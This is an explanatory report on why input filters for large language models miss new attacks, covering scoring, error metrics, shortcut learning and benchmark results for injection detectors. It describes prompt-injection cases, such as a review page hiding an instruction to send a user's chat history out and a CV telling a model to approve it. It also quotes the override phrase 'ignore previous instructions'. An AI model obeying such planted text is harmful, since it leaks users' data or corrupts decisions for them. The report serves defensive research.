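# Limits of input filters for large language models: new attacks, language coverage and reliance on an outside provider

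## What an input filter does and how its errors are counted

An input filter, or input guardrail, is a program that reads text before a large language model does and either passes it on or blocks it. Companies that build chatbots, coding assistants and similar applications place filters in front of the language model (the main model) to block requests for forbidden material and text meant to take control of the model. Developers also train main models to refuse harmful requests, but in the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training methods are not robust enough to be the only safeguard.

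Filters have three known limits. They learn from past attacks and miss new ones. Their training text is mostly English, and they are weaker in many other languages. Many run on an outside provider's servers, so the application's availability and its users' privacy depend on that provider.

### From text to verdict

Most filters turn a text into a number and compare the number with a threshold. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, describe a small filter whose steps are easy to follow. A prompt arrives, and a short program first checks it for encoded passages and decodes any that it finds. An embedding model then converts the prompt into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results together with a constant, and so arrives at a raw score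 z. A standard formula squeezes z into a harm probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If p is at or above the threshold, the filter blocks the prompt, and the user typically gets a stock refusal instead of an answer. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the main model.

Ahmed and colleagues set the default threshold at 0.25 after trying values on validation data. A prompt with a raw score of −0.5 has a harm probability of about 0.38, so this filter blocks it even though the classifier rates it as more likely harmless than harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the same prompt would pass. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. One family of attacks scored so low that the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.03 to catch them well.

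An input filter can also check text that doesn't come from a user. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, and reading what they return, which can contain an attack. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defences for agents, ran Prompt Guard 2, a small filter from Meta, on every new tool response. The set-up uses a safety score, where lower means less safe, and replaces the whole response with a one-line notice if the score is below 0.5.

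*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning agent that opens a review page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. If the filter flags the page, the page never enters the agent's context, which is the text the model has in view. If the filter misses it, the agent may follow the attacker's instruction. If the filter raises a false alarm, the agent loses the entire page, including the genuine reviews, and may be unable to finish the job.

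### What filters look for

A harmful request openly asks for something that the operator's rules forbid. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give output that its rules forbid. A plain question about how to forge a passport is a harmful request, but it becomes a jailbreak only when the user puts it inside a story designed to make the model set its rules aside.

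Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the system directly and the instruction arrives in a document, web page or tool output. The attack works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

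Specialists disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP, a software-security foundation, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in its list of risks. NIST puts jailbreaks under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's main user. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post about NIST's taxonomy, Simon Willison calls it a mistake to classify jailbreaking as prompt injection at all. For filters, it helps to keep the two separate. In a jailbreak the user is working against the operator's rules, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim, and the planted instruction, such as a request to approve a CV, may look harmless in itself.

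"Zero-day" comes from software security. NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* defines the term as an attack on a previously unknown flaw in hardware, firmware or software. According to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*, the phrase first counted the days since a program's release and referred to copies that hackers obtained before that date, but later came to refer to the time a vendor had had to fix a flaw. For an input filter, a zero-day attack is an attack whose type was absent from the filter's training data and rules when it was first used. An attack may therefore be zero-day for one filter but not for another that was trained on that type.

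### Kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a handwritten list of patterns, with no learned component. The patterns are phrases, or regular expressions that match many variants of a phrase, drawn from attacks people have already seen. The filter blocks any input that matches one. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, describes such lists as fast and transparent, since anyone can look up which pattern matched.

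Reflex-Guard is an example of a second design, which uses a small classifier on top of text embeddings. The embedding model is already trained on general text, and only the classifier is trained to recognize attacks. Ahmed and colleagues gathered 30,568 harmful and harmless prompts from five sources and tried seven kinds of classifier on the same embeddings. The embedding model has about 33 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, compared with billions in a typical main model. Ahmed and colleagues report that the filter takes 37.6 milliseconds in total to go from prompt to verdict.

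An encoder reads a text and outputs numbers about it, whereas a chatbot's model writes a continuation. To fine-tune an encoder as a filter, developers start with one already trained on general language and train the entire network further on examples of attacks and harmless text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first Prompt Guard, an 86-million-parameter encoder with one label for direct jailbreaks and another for indirect prompt injections. For the second version, Chennabasappa and colleagues narrowed the target to explicit jailbreak techniques, wherever they appear, and trained on a larger and more varied set of attacks and harmless text. They also released a 22-million-parameter model that takes 19.3 milliseconds to process 512 tokens (word pieces) on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 92.4 for the larger model.

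A language model can itself serve as the guard. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early and much-copied example. Inan and colleagues started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the smallest in its family, and fine-tuned it to classify. Its input has four parts:

- the policy, as a numbered list of categories with a description of what each one allows and forbids
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's replies
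- the conversation
- the output format

The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories on a second line. The score is the probability the model assigns to that first word, so an operator can set a threshold, as with any other filter.

The training data consisted of only 13,997 prompts, each with a response, all in English. The prompts came from an existing Anthropic dataset, a Llama model wrote the responses, and Meta's in-house red team (staff who test systems by attacking them) labelled both. Three quarters of the data went into fine-tuning and the rest into evaluation. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

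Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change the rules without retraining. To train the model to follow the policy it was given, Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from some training examples. If this removed every category that a text violated, they changed the text's label to "safe". They then tested the model on a dataset that OpenAI had built around different categories. Without adaptation, it scored 0.837 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each in the input, it scored 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own filter. The drawback is that every check requires running a second large model.

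Classifiers that use the main model's internal activations avoid most of that extra computation. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on its way from input to output. Kramár and colleagues took them from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one list of numbers per token, and trained small classifiers called probes to distinguish requests for help with cyberattacks from other prompts. The main model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe adds work. By the time the probe runs, the main model has already processed the prompt, so the probe can only prevent the answer. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, so people who rent the model over a network can't use one.

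Designers can combine different kinds of filter. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model for a second check. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the running cost, though the error bars were wide. Google DeepMind has since drawn on this work to put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

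### Counting errors

A filter can let an attack through or block something harmless. Four measures describe how often it does either:

- Detection rate = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks. Papers also call it recall or the true-positive rate. The remainder is the miss rate.
- False-alarm rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs. The usual technical name is false-positive rate.
- Precision = attacks flagged ÷ all inputs flagged.
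- F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate). This is the harmonic mean of the two, and it is low whenever either of them is low.

Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts, of which 500 are attacks, and its filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless prompts | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
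| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

Precision is 450 ÷ 1,445, or about 31%, and F1 is 0.46. More than two thirds of the prompts this filter blocks are harmless. The cause is the base rate, the share of attacks in the traffic. Harmless prompts outnumber attacks by 199 to 1, so the small share that the filter wrongly blocks still outnumbers the attacks it catches. If half of the 100,000 prompts had been attacks, the same filter would have had a precision of 98.9%. Researchers often test filters on sets with roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and precision or F1 from such a test is a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix, so they are safer to apply to ordinary traffic, provided that the attacks and harmless prompts in the test resemble those in use.

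Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the filter classifies correctly, is even more misleading. In the example it is just under 99%, but a filter that let everything through would score 99.5%. Published results have the same problem. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of guardrails, lists a fine-tuned BERT encoder with an accuracy of 96.2% and a precision of 47.1%, so more than half of its alarms were false. Llama Guard 2, a successor to the 2023 model, had almost the same accuracy, 96.1%, but missed half of the attacks.

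Each of these figures applies to a single threshold. AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random scoring would give 0.5, and 1 means that every attack scores higher than every harmless input. However, AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use because they would block a large part of the harmless traffic. Testers therefore also measure detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. They set the threshold so that the filter flags 1% of the harmless inputs, and then count the attacks it catches.

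A filter can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false-alarm rate. On a private English benchmark at Meta, Chennabasappa and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.98 for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the older model caught only 21.2% of attacks, while the newer one caught 97.5%. This can happen when slightly more than 1% of harmless texts score as high as most of the attacks. Such a small group barely affects AUC, but an operator who wants no more than 1% false alarms has to set the threshold above those texts' scores, and the filter then misses most of the attacks.

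The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. They gave false alarms the most weight because requests for help attacking computers look much like requests for help defending them, which are far more common.

A filter's false-alarm rate also depends on the harmless text used to test it. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a competing filter, reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 96% of the harmless items in one test of agent tasks and 98% in a set of real chatbot conversations. These rates are so far from Meta's that a difference in set-up, such as the threshold, may explain part of the gap. But false alarms are also harder to avoid on conversations full of rude or risky talk than on bland ones. Scores also depend on what a filter is built to catch. In the same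 comparison, Llama Guard 3, which is designed to detect harmful content, had an F1 of about 0.06 on a test of prompt injection.

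## Why a filter trained on past attacks misses new ones

Developers train a filter on texts that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. Training adjusts the filter's weights until the attacks in this set tend to score high and the harmless texts low, and a threshold on the score sets the boundary between the two groups. The examples determine where this boundary runs only among texts similar to them, but the filter also scores texts unlike any in the set.

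### A filter with one feature

A toy filter makes the problem easy to see. It uses the same formula as Reflex-Guard to turn a raw score z into a probability p, but it looks for only one thing, the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Let x be 1 if the text contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't:

z = −2 + 3x

The −2 is the bias, which the filter adds for every text, and the 3 is the weight on the phrase. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter gives the following results for four texts.

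| Text | x | z | p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that uses the phrase | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | Blocked |
| Attack with the same aim in other words | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | Passed |
| Security newsletter that quotes the phrase as a warning | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | Blocked |
| Ordinary question | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | Passed |

The weight on the phrase causes both the miss and the false alarm. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the reworded attack has the same score as the ordinary question. A threshold of 0.1 would catch the attack but also block every other text.

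Training can easily produce such a filter. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit this formula, reproduces the proportions in the training set when there is only one yes-or-no feature. Suppose 1,000 training texts contain the phrase and 731 of them are attacks, while another 1,000 lack it and 119 of those are attacks. The fitted bias is then −2 and the weight 3. On the training set, the filter catches 731 of the 850 attacks and blocks 269 harmless texts, but it will catch no attacks if attackers stop using the phrase.

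Real filters weigh hundreds or thousands of features, and a gap in the training set can leave any of them without a useful weight. At each step of logistic regression, training changes the weight on feature j in proportion to

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all training texts. For text i, yᵢ is 1 if the text is an attack and 0 if it is harmless, pᵢ is the filter's current probability, and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j. If the feature appears in no training text, every term is zero and the weight stays at its starting value, normally zero. If that feature is an attack's only warning sign, the attack's score then depends on the bias alone, and in the toy filter that score is 0.12.

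The training set also can't determine how to divide weight between features that always occur together. Suppose every training text with the phrase also asks the model to reveal a password, and no other text does. The filter now has two weights, one for the phrase and one for the request, and any pair that adds up to 3 fits the training set equally well. A new attack that asks for the password without using the phrase scores 0.12 if the phrase has all the weight, 0.38 if the weight is split evenly, and 0.73 if the request has all of it.

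### Shortcuts in the training data

Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing because it had learned to use location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have solved the training set, so nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting far more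 data doesn't reliably help, since large datasets have systematic biases too.

Training sets for attack detection contain many surface features that a model can use as shortcuts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) lists three. Attacks often contain certain trigger words, while harmless texts with the same words are scarce. Indirect injections tend to come near the end of the input, because that is where tool output goes. Security-related tasks, such as checking a user's permissions, also appear more often in attacks than in harmless examples. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also point out that a label marks a text as an attack without recording what makes it one. If a surface feature predicts the label better than the text's intent does, training can therefore reduce errors by relying on that feature. Both papers focus on main models fine-tuned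 to resist injection, but filters learn from the same kind of data and labels.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *False Sense of Security*. They tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a main model's activations. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, and it correctly classified over 98% of unseen texts from the same two datasets. A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on such data, so the task didn't require any understanding of harm.

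The researchers then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of the malicious questions with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these innocent questions as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the innocent questions to break the original pattern, the probes classified between 83% and 100% of them correctly. The meaning had stayed the same, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The main models recognized at least 96% of the malicious questions when the researchers asked them to classify the texts, so they could distinguish harmful from harmless content even though the probes relied on patterns that were easier to detect.

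The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the questions in two malicious datasets that were not in their training data. But each probe was trained on only one source of malicious text, so a filter with more varied training would probably do better.

### New wording and new harms

An attack can be new in form, where a known harm appears in unfamiliar wording, such as a request to forge a passport in a style or format that the training set lacks. It can also be new in content, where the wording is ordinary but nobody has labelled that harm.

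Machine-learning researchers draw much the same line. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a study of image classifiers, calls the arrival of new categories semantic shift and a change in other features covariate shift. A self-driving car's camera meets covariate shift when night falls, because a bicycle looks different but is still a bicycle. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language tasks, defines covariate shift with two conditions:

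p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x)

Here x is the input and y is the correct label. Inputs become more or less common than they were in training, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Attacks that are new only in form fit this description, since a request to forge a passport deserves the same label however the user words it. The filter misses the reworded request because the request lacks the features with large weights, and the features it does have may never have acquired a weight. The reworded attack on the toy filter is an example.

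Unfamiliar formatting can also lead a filter to flag harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, includes tests on prompts in unfamiliar formats, such as that of a tool's output. These formats mainly increase false alarms, which *PIDS-Bench* attributes to associations with surface form that the detectors learned in training.

A filter can also miss a request because the type of harm is new to it, even when the wording is familiar. For example, a polite request to work out where a stranger lives from her holiday photographs fits none of Llama Guard's six original categories well, and its wording resembles thousands of harmless questions that the filter has learned to pass. If the training set did include similar requests, annotators who followed the six categories would have marked them as safe, and training would have taught the filter to let them through.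 Better recognition of unusual wording wouldn't help. Someone has to decide that the request is harmful, then train the filter on new labels or give it a new written rule.

A filter may miss a new kind of harm even when given a written rule against it. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents an image filter, reports a test on eight categories absent from that filter's training data, including gambling, cults and bullying. Each model received a written policy and four examples. Two specialised guard models, LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3, did much worse than general-purpose models that could read images. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on one extreme policy produced an image filter that called everything safe and scored 0% under every other policy. Reinforcement learning on the same data generalised better, so the training method matters as well as the examples.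 For text filters, *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding one benchmark's own policies to the training data raised the score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, while scores on two other benchmarks barely changed.

### Testing on datasets the classifier has never seen

Developers usually estimate how well a filter will do on new text by testing it on data held back from training. Whether this works depends on which data they hold back. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared two ways of holding back data, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts were harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secret information, and the harmless ones ranged from office emails to everyday questions.

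Fomin fed each text to a language model and recorded the activations at the last token of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per text. He then trained a linear classifier on these numbers using logistic regression. The classifier works like the toy filter but has 4,096 weights instead of one.

Fomin's first method was five-fold cross-validation, which is standard in the field. It shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset contributes texts to every part, so the classifier has always seen other texts from the source it is facing. The second method, the leave-one-dataset-out test, holds back a whole dataset:

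LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the dataset that Fomin left out, f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on all the others, and Metric is a measure such as accuracy or AUC. He merged one very small dataset into a related one, which left 17 rounds of the test. He also pooled the scores from all 17 rounds to calculate a single AUC.

| Main model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen datasets | Gap in points, as reported |
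|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the gap that Fomin states.)

An AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation means that a randomly chosen harmless text scores higher than a randomly chosen attack about once in 250 draws. On unseen datasets, where the AUC falls to 0.912, this happens about once in 11 draws. Part of the fall may come from pooling scores across rounds, because each round produces a separate classifier and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another.

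Results for single datasets at a fixed threshold of 0.5 don't have this problem, and they also show large drops in accuracy. In a dataset of attempts to get a password out of a model, the Llama classifier caught 99.5% of the attempts when its training data included other texts from that dataset and 79.4% when it didn't. On a dataset of harmless Enron emails, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the training data left out that dataset. On another dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The paired figures come from different samples of each dataset, so the differences are approximate.

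The size of the drop is hard to predict. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second when each was left out of training. It also caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool responses, while the classifier on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer therefore can't estimate the likely score on new attacks by subtracting a standard amount from the cross-validation score.

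Fomin also held out entire categories of attack, which comes closer to testing the classifier on new content. With AdvBench and HarmBench both missing from the training data, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets lie close together in the model's activations, so training on one had helped the classifier recognize the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks and on indirect injections fell by only about one point. For jailbreaks, one likely reason is that several of the mixed datasets still in the training data also contained them.

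### How much depends on recognizing the dataset

A classifier can score well in cross-validation by recognizing where a text comes from. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts. If every Enron email is harmless, a classifier that has learned what an Enron email looks like can label it correctly without having learned anything about attacks. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem in a pneumonia classifier, which did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token on the scan, and based its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

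Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to see what his classifiers relied on. This second neural network rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features. For Llama-3.1-8B the list has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero for each token. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as role-play or garbled characters, whereas a single number in the raw activations usually mixes several.

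He first trained a classifier to identify a text's source dataset from these features. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the baseline. A similar classifier on the raw activations reached 89.1%. The information needed for a shortcut is easy to find, though this alone doesn't mean an attack classifier uses it.

Fomin's retention metric tests how far the weight on each feature depends on one particular dataset:

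rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the classifier trained on all datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. Retention is the lowest ratio of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ to wⱼ over all the datasets. For example, a feature might have a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. If the lowest weight is 1.8 when Fomin leaves out each dataset in turn, retention is 0.9 and the feature is useful across many sources. If the weight drops to 0.06 without one dataset, retention is 0.03, and almost all of the feature's value came from that dataset. A negative ratio means that a sign of attack has become a sign of harmlessness, or the reverse.

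Fomin examined the 50 features with the largest weights and counted those with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. There were 14 on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts barely distinguished attacks from harmless texts and mainly reflected the dataset. The other six were active much more often on attacks, so they would have passed a simple check for good features. They failed only when a particular dataset was missing from training.

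However, these features may not cause the fall on unseen datasets, and Fomin does not claim that they do. When he removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for the loss.

He puts more weight on a different experiment, in which he found the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified which dataset a text came from, removed them, and retrained the attack classifier. Performance on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 on average. The directions that identify a dataset must therefore also carry some of the information that separates attacks from harmless text. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

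### Attempts to close the gap

Removing those 16 directions was one of seven standard remedies Fomin tried, all developed for classifiers that have to work across several sources of data. He tested six on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | What it does | Change on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
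| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Gives texts from small datasets more influence | −1.0 |
| Weighting by square root of size | Does the same more mildly | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack category | Gives each category of attack equal influence | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances attacks and harmless texts within each dataset | 0.0 |
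| Removing shortcut features | Sets the 22 shortcuts found on Gemma to zero | +0.7 |

None of them comes near closing the 8-point gap. Domain-adversarial training was also unstable, with large swings on individual datasets. Fomin tuned the methods reasonably but not exhaustively, so better settings may exist. Still, most of these remedies assume that a developer can suppress the features that identify the dataset while keeping those that identify an attack, and his projection experiment suggests that these features overlap.

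A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), had somewhat more success. It adds a short instruction after the user's text that asks the main model to classify the input, and the classifier reads the model's activations at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on three open models, average AUC rose by up to about 4 points, with gains in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes A and B raised AUC about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

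In one of the models, Gemma-4-12B, the instruction made attacks from different datasets look more alike in the activations. For each dataset, one direction in the activations separates attacks from harmless text. The average agreement between these directions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, rose from 0.18 without the instruction to 0.90 with it. Without the instruction, a classifier trained on one source of attacks therefore relied on a direction nearly unrelated to the one that separates attacks in the next source. In the other two models, the attack directions already generalised well across sources, so the instruction added little.

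The method still leaves large errors at the low false-alarm rates that operators need. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B caught 5% to 78% of the attacks in an unseen dataset when it had no instruction, and 31% to 94% when the instruction named the real classes. David and Fomin present the method as a way to rank inputs better and do not claim that it removes the gap.

### Whether the choice of datasets explains the gap

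One could object that the gap comes from how Fomin's benchmark is built. Many of its datasets contain only one class, so a filter can easily get the label right by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A company with a better mix of training data might see no gap.

Fomin checked this by restricting the comparison to datasets that contain both attacks and harmless texts. Across five of them, accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test was on average 12.5 points lower than in cross-validation, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. He left out a sixth dataset, BIPIA, because it is almost single-class, with attacks making up 95.3% of its texts. Including it raises the average gap to 41.1 points. These accuracy gaps aren't directly comparable with the 8.4 points of AUC, but the problem isn't confined to single-class data.

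Single-class datasets probably make the problem worse, since three of them account for 11 of the 14 shortcuts on Llama. Some of the gap may also come from disagreement between datasets about what an attack is. One of the mixed datasets includes prompts about political bias among its attacks. A classifier trained on data that defines attacks differently will be marked wrong on such prompts, however well it generalises.

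Duplicates, by contrast, seem to narrow the gap. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, so even the harder test includes some material familiar to the classifier. He expects removing the copies would widen the gap.

The leave-one-dataset-out test is also milder than a real attack because nobody wrote the texts in the unseen dataset to defeat the classifier. An attacker who can try many wordings and keep the ones that pass may do considerably better than these results suggest.

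Fomin's figures describe linear research classifiers that read a main model's activations and learn from public datasets. Released filters differ in design and often in training data, so his gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points doesn't carry over to them. They also seem to rely on shortcuts. All five released filters that Li and colleagues tested raised fewer false alarms once the researchers deleted trigger words from harmless prompts, and *InjecGuard* (2024) traces false alarms by one of those filters to the word "ignore". Finding out how many unfamiliar attacks a released filter misses requires testing that filter.

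## How far detection falls on unfamiliar inputs

On Meta's private benchmark, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested the same model at the same false-alarm rate on three public benchmarks and found that it caught 69.4%, 57.9% and 10.4% of attacks. Part of the difference is that the benchmarks define attacks differently, and many of the injections in the public ones use none of the explicit jailbreak techniques that this model targets.

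Liu tested fifteen released filters for prompt injection, ranging from 2023 encoders to models released in 2026 specifically for agents. Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as judges. They received the user's request with each tool output and classified whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

### Tool outputs with certain labels

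A filter in an agent mostly processes tool outputs, such as calendar entries, bank records and short confirmations. To measure false alarms on outputs certain to be harmless, Liu used two benchmarks that include a correct list of tool calls for every task. AgentDojo simulates an assistant with access to office software, travel bookings, a bank account and Slack, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

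Liu ran the listed calls directly, without a language model, in an environment with no planted attacks. Every output is therefore harmless by construction and needs no manual labeling. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

Liu planted published injections in the benchmarks' data, ran the same calls again and labelled each output that changed as containing an injection and the rest as harmless. Liu had first tried the simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack's text, but because AgentDojo reformats long passages, this mislabelled every output that carried one common type of attack as harmless.

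The main AgentDojo test has 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs, and the τ-bench test has 584 injected and 1,533 harmless ones. The third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Liu used 2,435 injected and 1,200 harmless texts from it.

Liu set each filter's 1% threshold separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's harmless texts. This favours the filters, since an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic.

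### Rankings that change with the benchmark

The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate for seven of the fifteen filters.

| Filter | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
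| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold of 0.5, it catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Limiting false alarms to 1% means flagging at most five of the 585 harmless outputs, which requires a threshold above the scores of nearly all the injections.

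Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree (the letter has nothing to do with τ-bench). It looks at every pair of filters and checks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. If C is the number of pairs on which they agree and D the number on which they disagree, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fifteen filters make 105 pairs. BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 of these pairs in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so τ is 0.01, and choosing the filter with the higher BIPIA score would pick the better one on AgentDojo only about half the time. The two agent benchmarks rank 67 pairs in the same order, which gives a τ of 0.28. With only fifteen filters, a value of that size could easily arise by chance.

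Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of filter on the same data and tested them on three unfamiliar sets. Here too, the best filter changed with the test set. Fine-tuned encoders did best overall, but a simple model based on word frequencies was competitive with them when the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks.

The general-purpose judges were more consistent across the agent benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B caught 57.4% of the injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, and Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% and 78.3%. The Llama model's training data ends six months before the release of AgentDojo, so it can't have memorized the attacks. However, its AgentDojo figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 26.6% to 75.2%, because a few harmless outputs with high scores determine where the threshold falls. On BIPIA, Qwen caught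 only 14.9% of the injections and Llama only 8.3%.

All these injections are fixed texts from published benchmarks. Attackers who adapt to a particular filter lower its detection rate further, so static tests like these give an upper bound on detection.

### The form of the training inputs

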